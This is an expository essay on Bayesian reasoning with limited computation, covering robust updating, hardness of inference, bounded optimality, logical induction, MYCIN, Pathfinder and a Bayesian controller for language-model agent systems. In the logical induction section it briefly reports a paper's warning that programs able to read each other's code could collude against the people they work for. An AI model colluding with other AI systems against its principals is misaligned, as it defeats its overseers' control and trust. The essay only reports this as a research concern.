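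Suppose the factory mechanic knows that 1% of machines are faulty and that the alarm detects 90% of faults, but knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 5% and 20%. Opening a machine costs $100, and leaving a faulty machine closed costs $1,000. He never opens a machine whose alarm is silent. The table gives his expected cost per machine if he opens the machine when an alarm sounds, and if he leaves it closed.

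| Plan | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the machine | $6.85 | $21.70 | $21.70 |
| Leave it closed | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Under the worst-case rule, he leaves the machine closed. He needs no probability for the false-alarm rate, and the cost stays at 10 dollars even if the rate drifts unpredictably. A Bayesian would need a prior over the rates, and would open the machine if a rate of 5% seemed likely enough.

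When an alarm sounds, the obvious approach is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The probability of a fault is then 15.4% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 4.3% if it is 20%. Leaving the machine closed now has an expected cost of up to 154 dollars, while opening it costs 100, so under the worst-case rule he should open it, which means abandoning his plan although nothing unexpected has happened.

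Kosoy and Appel prevent this by changing the update. They leave the probabilities that survive the evidence as they are, instead of rescaling them, and add the expected cost of the cases that the evidence ruled out. Here the two distributions keep total weights of 5.85% and 20.7%, which are their probabilities of an alarm, and the added cost is the one dollar expected from faulty machines with silent alarms. These numbers reproduce the table, so the mechanic sticks to his plan. But his updated beliefs now depend on what he stood to lose in situations that did not occur. A user who only wants the probability of a fault can't get an answer independent of the costs.

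The rule is also pessimistic. If the real false-alarm rate is 5%, the mechanic pays 10 dollars per machine when he could have paid 6.85. A wider set protects him against more possibilities but makes him more cautious, and if he includes every possible distribution, the worst case may be equally bad whatever he does. Someone still has to choose the sets, and a reasoner who considers several needs a prior over them. The computation is also harder, because the reasoner has to search each set for its worst distribution, while a Bayesian needs only one average.

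## Reasoning with limited computation

Even the single average that a Bayesian needs can take too much computation. The factory alarm example had only four possibilities, so it could be worked out by hand. But a machine with 30 parts, each either working or broken, has 2³⁰ possible states, or about a billion. The joint distribution, a table that gives the probability of every state, has an entry for each one. To find the probability that one part is broken, a program that uses the table directly has to add up half of the entries. With 300 parts, the table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

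Engineers usually avoid the full table by drawing a Bayesian network. An arrow from the pump to the motor means the probability of a broken motor depends directly on whether the pump works. If no part depends directly on more than three others, each part needs at most eight probabilities, one for each combination of states of the parts it depends on. The whole machine then needs at most 240 numbers.

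This solves the storage problem but not always the computing problem. If there is never more than one route between two parts, a program can pass partial results along the arrows, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. This method fails when the network has loops. For example, a worn pump might overheat the motor both directly and through the coolant, and the program then has to keep track of combinations. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, written in 1987) points out that medical problems often need networks with such loops.

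### How hard is exact inference?

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For example, the puzzle might be to set 30 switches so that they meet every condition on a list, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 21 is on". The network has a variable for each switch, which is independently on or off with probability 1/2, a variable for each condition, which is true exactly when the switches meet it, and a final variable that is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The probability that the final variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰, so a program that computes it also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

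Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. A fast method for this puzzle would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems in scheduling, design and logic. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as all of these. Decades of work have not produced a fast method for the puzzle, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

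An approximate answer is sometimes easier to get. A program can set the switches at random many times and count how often all the conditions hold. About 18,400 runs give a 95% chance of being within one percentage point of the correct probability, however many switches there are. But inference usually starts from evidence, and the program can only use the runs that match it. If the evidence had a prior probability of one in a billion, the program would need about a billion runs to get one match.

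Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no cleverer method avoids this problem in general. Suppose a program could always estimate the probability of one variable given the evidence with an error of less than 50 percentage points. We use it to estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that all the conditions hold. If it returns 50% or more, the true probability can't be 0, so some solution has switch 1 on. If it returns less than 50%, the true probability can't be 100%, so some solution has switch 1 off. We set switch 1 accordingly and repeat the process for each remaining switch. After 30 estimates we have a complete setting of the switches, which solves the puzzle if any setting does. Providing even this weak guarantee is therefore NP-hard.

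If the usual belief is right, both theorems rule out a program that is fast and accurate for every network, but a particular network may be easy. The networks in these proofs contain variables that follow with certainty from others, so some of their probabilities are 0 or 1. In 1997 Dagum and Luby showed that sampling is fast if no probability in the network is close to 0 or 1 and the evidence concerns only a few variables.

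The theorems also give no reason to prefer heuristics, because a rule of thumb that always answered these questions accurately and quickly would solve the switch puzzle. The same is almost certainly true of amortized inference, in which engineers train a neural network to produce posteriors in one pass. A heuristic saves computation because its users accept some wrong answers or because their problems are easier than the worst case, and a Bayesian program can do so in the same ways.

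### Can approximation cure intractability?

In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij used such proofs to criticize a common defence of Bayesian models of the mind. Critics had said that brains can't carry out the enormous computations in these models, and some psychologists replied that the brain only approximates the answers. Their paper, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, argues that this reply doesn't help because the approximation is usually intractable too. The models often require finding the most probable explanation of the evidence, and in general, finding even an explanation that is guaranteed to be close to the best one takes more time than any brain has.

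They recommend narrowing the problem instead. Psychologists can look for features of the situations people face that make exact or approximate inference fast, then test whether people do better when those features are present. One such feature is how interconnected the network is. If a program never has to consider more than six variables together, each step covers at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so 30 variables require at most about 1,900 combinations instead of a billion.

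A defender can object that a method may come close to the posterior on most ordinary problems without any guarantee for the rest. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij don't deny this, and they even allow that the brain may run the algorithms that Bayesian psychologists propose. But they argue that calling a method approximate is uninformative unless somebody says which problems it covers. Horvitz calls a method an approximation if its result has a well-defined margin of error, and a heuristic if its performance is uncertain. By this definition, a program that usually comes close to the posterior for unknown reasons is a heuristic, and its users have to test it to find out where it works.

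### Deciding how long to think

Horvitz wanted the theory itself to account for the resources that computation uses. A perfect diagnosis can't help a patient who has already died. He therefore divides the value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the patient and the harm caused by the delay. A system should use metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, to choose the method and stopping time that best balance the two.

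Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care who develops breathing trouble. A system has to estimate the probability of some condition before it decides on an expensive treatment. One method is sampling, which gets steadily more precise. Another leaves the less important links out of the network, so it gives a useful answer sooner but then improves more slowly. Horvitz sketches curves without values, so we will use made-up numbers. Suppose that after t minutes the answer from sampling is worth 100 × (1 − e^(−t/4)) points and the answer from the simplified network is worth 60 × (1 − e^(−t)) points, before any deduction for delay. Each minute of delay reduces these values by about 5% while the patient is stable and by 39% once the patient is deteriorating. A rule of thumb that doctors stored in the system beforehand is worth 25 points and takes no time.

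| Method | Stable patient: stop after | Value | Deteriorating patient: stop after | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 7.2 minutes | 58 | 1.6 minutes | 15 |
| Simplified network | 3.0 minutes | 49 | 1.1 minutes | 23 |
| Stored rule | at once | 25 | at once | 25 |

Of the three methods, sampling works best for the stable patient but worst in the emergency, where the stored rule works best. Horvitz concludes that tight time limits can turn "devout Bayesians" into users of heuristics, which fits Lehner's view that Bayesian reasoning can favour a non-Bayesian procedure.

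However, working out the best stopping time takes time, and deciding whether that is worthwhile takes more. In a footnote, Horvitz accepts that someone has to cut off this regress with a limit based on experience or a heuristic. His scheme works well when reasoning about the methods takes much less computation than running them, as it does when a hospital prepares the curves in advance. It helps little with a new kind of problem, for which nobody knows the curves.

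### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper from 1995, try to escape the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Russell is the same researcher who now argues for well-founded AI. In the classical definition, a perfectly rational agent follows the best possible function f from observations to actions:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

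V is the average score over a set of environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. No machine may be able to carry out this function, because choosing the best action usually takes longer than the situation allows. A program that searches a chess position to the end would eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would ignore the fact that its clock had run out. Their replacement compares only programs l that a particular machine M can run:

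$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

An agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal. By definition, some program can meet this standard. The formula needs no separate term for computation time, because a program that computes for too long gets a low score.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. Suppose it has a quick neural network that takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes four seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. With the quick network alone, it sorts 54% of letters correctly, because one time in ten the next letter arrives before the network has finished. The slow network alone also gets 54%, but running the quick network and then the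 slow one gets 69%. They proved that a single network is always enough when the deadline is known, and they gave a method for finding the best sequence when the deadline is uncertain. In their simulation, which had 40 networks to choose from, the best sequence beat the best single network by about 7% at the ideal speed of six letters a minute, on the same hardware.

The obvious objection is that finding the best program is itself hard. For a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, Russell and Subramanian count 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. One partial answer is that the designer searches once, before the machine goes to work, so the search doesn't take time from every decision as metareasoning does. The search is also easy for the mail sorter, because its programs are short lists of ready-made parts. With 40 networks that take 1 to 40 seconds to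 run, it requires only about a million steps. For richer sets of programs, Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Shlomo Zilberstein, who has worked with Russell, agrees and thinks metareasoning is more promising.

Russell and Subramanian also offer a weaker goal, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, for all problems above some level of complexity. The required speedup can be small. Suppose a designer has good programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, but doesn't know which deadline will apply. She can run them one after another. For any deadline of t seconds, one of the programs was built for a deadline between t and 2t, and running everything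 up to and including that program takes less than 4t seconds. A machine four times as fast will therefore produce an answer by the deadline that is at least as good as if she had known the deadline in advance.

Bounded optimality is a standard for the designer and implies little about how the program works internally. Take-the-best could be the bounded-optimal way to compare cities on a small enough machine. The idea resembles ecological rationality, with the machine's limits added to the description of the environment. Yet the designer still needs probabilities for the environments, because V is an average over them, so the designer has to choose a prior instead of the machine. The standard also applies only to the program's overall score, so a user can't use it to judge whether a particular belief, such as a 9.2% chance of a fault, is reasonable.

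### Uncertainty about logical facts

Someone who hasn't finished a calculation may still need an opinion about its result. For example, most people would say there is a 10% chance that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, and they would refuse to bet at other odds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that probability theory doesn't allow the sensible answer of 10%. Coherence requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the reasoner has to be as certain of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability has to be 0.

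A coherent reasoner must be certain of every theorem from the start, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Such a reasoner would know immediately whether any switch puzzle has a solution. Someone who falls short of this needs more time to think, and no amount of evidence about the world will help. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the general point that obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so nobody should expect a limited reasoner's estimates to obey them.

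The statistician I. J. Good noticed the problem in 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule, so that a reasoner has to respect an implication only after proving it. This permits 10%, but it also permits 99%. Ordinary Dutch books don't favor either answer, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money for certain from anyone who hasn't, whichever answer they gave. A theory for limited reasoners needs some other basis for preferring 10%.

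### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found one by limiting the bookmaker as well. Their reasoner sets prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's degree of belief in the statement, as with the tickets in de Finetti's betting argument. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices, which it revises every day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

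The other side of the market consists of traders. A trader is a procedure that produces a trading strategy each day in polynomial time, which means that its computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at whatever prices the reasoner announces. Some traders use a little arithmetic and others look for patterns in past prices, but most are useless.

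Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents a share, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the statement is proved on some day t, the trader might lose everything it has paid, which is at most 50 cents times t. After that, each share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader like this, whose possible loss is limited while its profit grows without limit, exploits the market.

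The exact definition also has to cover statements that nobody will ever prove or refute, so it uses "worlds". A world marks every statement true or false, in a way that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in each of these worlds. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

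For example, suppose mathematicians prove "A or B" although neither A nor B has a proof. A trader who bought ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each has paid five dollars, and in every remaining world the shares are worth at least ten dollars. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), logical induction differs from a simpler market in counting this value before A or B is proved. The simpler market pays out only when a proof arrives, so its prices would measure the chance that somebody proves a statement. If neither A nor its negation had a proof, both prices should be close to zero, whereas in a logical inductor they come to add up to one.

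A reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. This is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, because it considers only efficiently computable strategies and tolerates bounded losses.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The criterion is easy to state, but it is less obvious that a computer program can meet it, because prices depend on what traders will do and traders react to prices. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so everyone should buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is false, so everyone should sell it. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price.

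Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm has three parts.

The first, MarketMaker, chooses prices that leave a given trader almost nothing to gain. Suppose the trader combines two strategies. One buys 0.7 − p shares of a statement at price p, selling if this number is negative, and the other buys 2 × (0.4 − p) shares. Together they order 1.5 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price one strategy buys 0.2 shares and the other sells 0.2, so the market risks nothing. The price is a weighted average of 70% and 40%, with twice the weight on the second because that strategy places larger orders. For many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. It implies that if a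 continuous rule raises each price when the trader buys and lowers it when the trader sells, keeping it between 0 and 1, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. MarketMaker searches for fractions close enough to these prices that on day n the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, so the trader's total gain always stays below one dollar.

Budgeter keeps a trader from losing more than a set budget of b dollars. If a new order could take the trader's losses past b dollars in some possible world, Budgeter scales the order down. A trader that has lost most of its budget can therefore move prices only slightly.

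TradingFirm combines every polynomial-time trader into one. Each day it adds the next trader from a list, and it includes copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 1/2^(k+b), so all the copies together can lose at most two dollars.

MarketMaker sets its prices against this firm. If some trader could exploit those prices, its copy with a large enough budget would earn unlimited profits inside the firm. The other copies could lose no more than two dollars between them, so the firm's profit would be unlimited too. But MarketMaker keeps that profit below one dollar, so no such trader exists and the prices meet the criterion.

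The weights in TradingFirm work much like Solomonoff's weights for programs. A trader early in the list has more influence at the start, and someone has to choose the order. So logical induction needs something like a prior, and two logical inductors with different lists can disagree for a long time.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from the criterion, nearly always by describing a trader who would get rich if the result were false. For example, every price converges to a limit, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, with a probability of 1 for every theorem. Statements that can be neither proved nor refuted have limiting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

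Coherence in the limit is a fairly weak property. A program that gives every statement a probability of 0 until it finds a proof also becomes certain of every theorem eventually. The more interesting results are about patterns the reasoner learns before it sees the proofs. Suppose a very slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n would prove the statement for that input, but might take far more than n days. A logical inductor still gives the statement about input n a probability close to 1 by day n, for all large enough n. Otherwise a trader could profit repeatedly by buying these statements at low prices and waiting for the proofs.

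Similarly, if no efficient method predicts whether the nth digit of π is a 7, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, because at any other price a trader could profit from the long-run frequency of 7s. Hacking's proposal left open why 10% is a better estimate than 99% before anyone does the calculation. The answer here is that an efficient strategy could exploit 99%.

A logical inductor can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. For a statement that its own price will be below 80 cents, the price moves so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't predict which side it will fall on. The inductor also normally expects its later estimates to be more accurate than its present ones, a property that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) emphasize in a short version of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

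No computable reasoner can both become certain of true general laws after seeing all their instances and be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues give up the first goal, so their reasoner may forever assign a true law about all numbers a probability of 90%.

### Why finite time is different

All the major guarantees concern what happens eventually, so a logical inductor can behave absurdly for any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on a finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for a billion days, provided that its later prices were those of a logical inductor. It would still meet the criterion because traders who bought at zero would make a large but limited profit.

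The specific algorithm performs better than the criterion requires, but not by enough to be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues say that its convergence bounds are poor and call it "ultimately impractical". MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. Ten statements priced in whole cents have 101¹⁰ (about 10²⁰) possible price combinations, and MarketMaker may have to check each one against 1,024 ways of marking the statements true or false. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the statements a user cares about, because it has no way of choosing which to work on next. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

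This limitation doesn't affect the theory's main claim, which is that a single rule can lead a computable reasoner to sensible beliefs about unproved mathematics. Before 2016 it wasn't clear that one rule could do this, and the argument from traders explains why the beliefs are sensible. But the criterion can't serve as a reference posterior in an experiment. If a language model gives an open conjecture a probability of 70% today, neither 70% nor any other figure violates the criterion, so an experimenter who wants to criticize the answer has to use another standard, such as the model's calibration on many similar conjectures.

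Later researchers have mostly extended the theory to new tasks. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. With limited computation, it can only distinguish between "proved" and "not proved yet". A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and revise it during the search for a proof. The paper also warns that programs that can read each other's code could collude against the people they work for.

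Such a program has to act as well as estimate, but logical induction is only a theory of belief. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that face a long series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π or games against other agents. In such games, assuming logical omniscience can lead to contradictions, because the opponent may be predicting the agent's choice. In Oesterheld's theory, hypotheses compete by predicting rewards. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that yield the high rewards they predict. This requirement also sets no deadlines, so an agent can meet it and still put off the first test of a hypothesis for a million years.

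## Programs that carry out the rule explicitly

In medicine, researchers had an early chance to compare Bayes' rule with an invented rule for handling evidence. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It used hundreds of if–then rules from specialists. For example, a rule might conclude that the organism is *Staphylococcus* if it is Gram-positive (a result of a laboratory stain) and grows in clumps. Few of these conclusions are certain, so each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that specified how far the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion.

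### MYCIN's certainty factors

If two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainty factors by the formula

$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2 - CF_1\,CF_2$$

so 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. One way to read this is that the first rule removes 60% of the doubt and the second removes half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20%.

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the belief that it removes. But in the 1986 paper *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (2013) showed that the order of the evidence matters under this definition. If the probability starts at 40%, evidence with a factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and evidence with a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then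 rises to 76%. MYCIN's formulas give the same result in either order, so they are inconsistent with this definition.

Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties that the factors were supposed to have, such as not depending on order. He then asked which probabilistic quantities have these properties. They all turn out to be versions of the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio. One version reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly. For favourable evidence it is

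$$CF = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

A factor of 0.6 then means that λ is 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 means that λ is 2. Multiplying the two values of λ gives 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8. In this step, at least, the invented rule was Bayes' rule on an unusual scale. The 0.8 leaves out the prior, so it is not a probability of 80%. If the prior is 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and the posterior is 36%.

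Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among patients who have the infection and among those who don't. Heckerman showed that MYCIN's factors need this assumption to have both a probabilistic meaning and the properties their inventors wanted. Two rules that rely on the same laboratory stain violate it.

The assumption is even harder to satisfy when there are three or more possible organisms, exactly one of which is present. If the organisms are A, B and C, one test result might rule out B and another might rule out A. Among patients without C, those with the first result have A and those with the second have B. If a further test is independent of the first two among patients without C, it must be equally likely to come out positive in both groups, so it can't help a doctor tell A from B. Heckerman concluded that certainty factors are unsuitable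 for more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses, but a doctor identifying an organism usually has many to consider.

MYCIN's formula for chains of rules has no probabilistic interpretation. In Heckerman's example, liking solo backpacking trips counts against being an extrovert with a factor of −0.5, and being an extrovert counts in favour of doing social work with a factor of 0.4. If all we know about someone is that they like such trips, MYCIN's factor for social work doesn't change, because a rule has no effect when the evidence counts against its condition. But if not being an extrovert counts against social work as strongly as being one counts for it, the factor for social work should be −0.2.

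### Why MYCIN did well anyway

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN in which eight specialists rated treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN's acceptability rating was 65%, and the ratings of five Stanford medical faculty members ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

The program's results also did not depend heavily on the exact numbers in the rules. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper rounded the certainty factors to increasingly coarse scales and reran ten cases. The results changed little until the scale had only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and even then the program identified the same organisms and recommended the same treatment in half of the cases.

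The task helps to explain this result. A doctor treating a dangerous infection chooses drugs that cover every likely organism, so a program can rank the organisms badly and still recommend a good treatment. The result shows that a heuristic can succeed in an environment that suits it. It is weaker evidence that MYCIN's probabilities were accurate, because they didn't need to be, and the evaluation covered only ten cases. The specialists also judged the treatments by their own opinions, so the evaluation could not reveal a mistake that most specialists make.

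### Pathfinder

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, object that traditional expert systems imitate experts and therefore tend to repeat their errors. They wanted a "normative" system, one that takes its facts from experts but combines them by the rules of probability and decision theory. Their system, Pathfinder, helps pathologists identify diseases from lymph-node tissue. In a study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, expert reviewers had to change up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

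Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and 130 features. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no question, a complete table would need 2¹³⁰ probabilities for each disease. The first probabilistic version avoided this with the "simple-Bayes" model, which treats the features as independent once the disease is known:

$$P(d \mid f_1,\dots,f_q) \;\propto\; P(d)\,P(f_1 \mid d)\cdots P(f_q \mid d)$$

Here d is a disease and the f's are the observed features. The model also assumes that the patient has exactly one of the diseases, which is reasonable for lymph nodes because diseases that occur together almost always affect different nodes or different parts of a node. But the independence assumption is false. In certain diseases, for example, a pathologist who sees abundant follicles (clusters of cells) should expect damage to the spaces between them.

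Other researchers had found that simple-Bayes programs became less accurate as they added features, and traced the problem to this assumption. Heckerman and colleagues therefore began by trying other methods. In 1988 Heckerman compared three methods inside Pathfinder: simple Bayes, a method that makes the additional independence assumption hidden in certainty factors, and a method related to Dempster–Shafer theory. Simple Bayes gave the most accurate diagnoses. This fits his analysis of MYCIN, because simple Bayes assumes independence only among patients with a given disease, while certainty factors also assume it among all the patients without that disease.

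The team then replaced simple Bayes with a Bayesian network, which can represent features that depend on one another. Heckerman and Nathwani's *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II* describes how Pathfinder uses the network to list the possible diseases efficiently despite these dependencies. The team built the network using similarity networks. The expert draws a small network of the features that distinguish each pair of similar diseases, and software merges the drawings. The final version has more than 14,000 probabilities, some as small as about one in a million, and most came from the judgment of one expert, Nathwani.

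*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (2016), a study from the early 1990s, compared the two versions on 53 cases to see whether the extra work was worthwhile. Expert ratings averaged about 8 out of 10 for simple Bayes and about 9 for the Bayesian network, which did at least as well as Nathwani. The study also used a measure from decision theory, the harm expected from acting on the program's probabilities. The two measures can give different results because some mistakes are more harmful than others. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis can be fatal.

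These comparisons are better evidence for the principle than the theorems are, because they test whole programs on a real task. They also show that the principle needs an accurate model to work well. Both versions applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the improvement came from a more accurate model of how the features are related.

Pathfinder could also recommend which feature to examine next. It calculated the net value of information, which is how much the result would improve the expected outcome of the best decision, minus the cost of the examination. To compare survival with money, the team asked Nathwani what he would pay to avoid small chances of death, and arrived at about 20 dollars for a one-in-a-million chance. When the team entered another patient's preferences, the diagnosis with the best expected outcome changed considerably, but the recommended features hardly changed. Heckerman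 and colleagues therefore let the program recommend features and left the diagnosis to people.

### Probabilistic programs and circuits

Pathfinder's engineers spent years on software for one branch of pathology. Probabilistic programming, which is part of Russell's plan for well-founded AI, makes such software reusable. For the factory alarm, an engineer writes a short program that simulates a machine that is faulty with probability 0.01 and an alarm that sounds with probability 0.90 if the machine is faulty and 0.09 if it isn't. She states that the alarm sounded and asks for the probability of a fault. The simplest inference software runs the program 100,000 times and keeps the roughly 9,810 runs in which the alarm sounds. About 900 of those have a fault, which gives 9.2%. She can change the model without writing a new inference method, but the hardness results for inference still apply.

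Probabilistic circuits restrict the form of the model to make inference fast. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes them as a cross between Bayesian networks and neural networks. A circuit consists of layers of weighted sums and products. The factory circuit has one product for faulty machines, another for sound ones, and a sum that weights them by 0.01 and 0.99. To find the probability of an alarm, the program sets every input about faults to 1, meaning the machine may be either faulty or sound, and evaluates the circuit to get 0.0981. A second pass with "faulty" fixed gives 0.009. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0981 gives a 9.2% probability that the machine is faulty, given an alarm.

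This works for large circuits because the parts of a product must concern different variables, and the parts of a sum must all concern the same variables. The program can then give exact answers to many kinds of question in time proportional to the circuit's size. An ordinary classifier that predicts a disease from symptoms can't answer such a range of questions, because it has no way to predict one symptom from the others. Some distributions still need enormous circuits, but an engineer can see how large a circuit is before relying on it.

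### A Bayesian controller for language models

Nobody could write down a model of everything a language model discusses. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using Bayes' rule to coordinate language models instead. Developers now build systems in which several language models call one another and use tools such as search engines and test runners. The paper argues that the layer that decides which model or tool to call, and when to stop, should be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but that the language models need not be.

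They give two main reasons for not making the language models themselves Bayesian. First, a fully Bayesian model would average its predictions over a posterior for all its weights, which takes too much computation, and existing models often violate Bayes' rule when they update. Second, token probabilities measure uncertainty about which words come next, and a model can be unsure of those but confident of the answer, or the reverse. A controller needs the probability of something that affects its next decision, such as whether a piece of code works.

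After each message z from a source i, the controller updates its probability r for each possible outcome y:

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; r_{\text{old}}(y)\;p_i(z \mid y)^{\alpha_i}$$

Developers estimate the likelihood p from earlier tasks with known outcomes. The exponent α reduces the weight of the evidence, like the learning rate in Grünwald and van Ommen's method, but each source has its own α.

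Suppose the controller gives new code a 50% chance of being correct, and 80% of correct programs pass a certain check, compared with 40% of faulty ones. If the code passes, the odds double from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability rises to 67%. If it then passes a second check with the same error rates, the controller may double the odds again and reach 80%, which is right if the second check is independent of the first. But if the second check only repeats the first, perhaps because both come from the same language model with the same prompt, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 67%.

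The controller can avoid counting evidence twice if its developers measure how often the code passes the second check after passing the first:

| Second check | Passes again if correct | Passes again if faulty | Posterior after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Repeats the first half of the time | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| Always repeats the first | 100% | 100% | 67% |

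The mistake can change what the system does. Suppose releasing faulty code costs 100 dollars and a human review costs 30. If the probability that the code is correct is 67%, releasing it has an expected cost of 33 dollars, so the controller should ask for the review. At 80%, the expected cost is 20 dollars, so it releases the code. The mistake also affects whether the controller runs the second check. An independent check would lower the expected cost from 30 dollars to about 23, so the controller should pay up to 6.67 dollars for it. A copy of the first check would not lower the expected cost, so the controller should pay nothing for it.

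Papamarkou and colleagues know about this problem and suggest either modelling the dependence, as in the table, or tempering, which is easier but cruder. In one of their schemes, the exponents depend on how well each source has predicted past outcomes, and they add up to a fixed maximum. If the maximum is 1 and the two checks have equal records, each gets an exponent of one half. Two passes then give 67%, which is correct if the second check is a copy of the first but too low if it is independent. Accuracy records can't distinguish these cases, because a copy is exactly as accurate as the original.

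Obtaining the likelihoods is harder. Passes and failures on a check are easy to count, but an agent may send a page of argument, and the agent's reliability may change when the tasks change. Papamarkou and colleagues admit that the controller might only move the problem of measuring uncertainty into estimating these likelihoods. They would learn the likelihoods from logs, keep recalibrating them, and make the controller cautious or have it call a human when its confidence is fragile. They also accept that calculating the exact value of information may be infeasible because it involves every sequence of later calls. They suggest looking only one call ahead, as Pathfinder did, though this can miss two tests that are useful only together.

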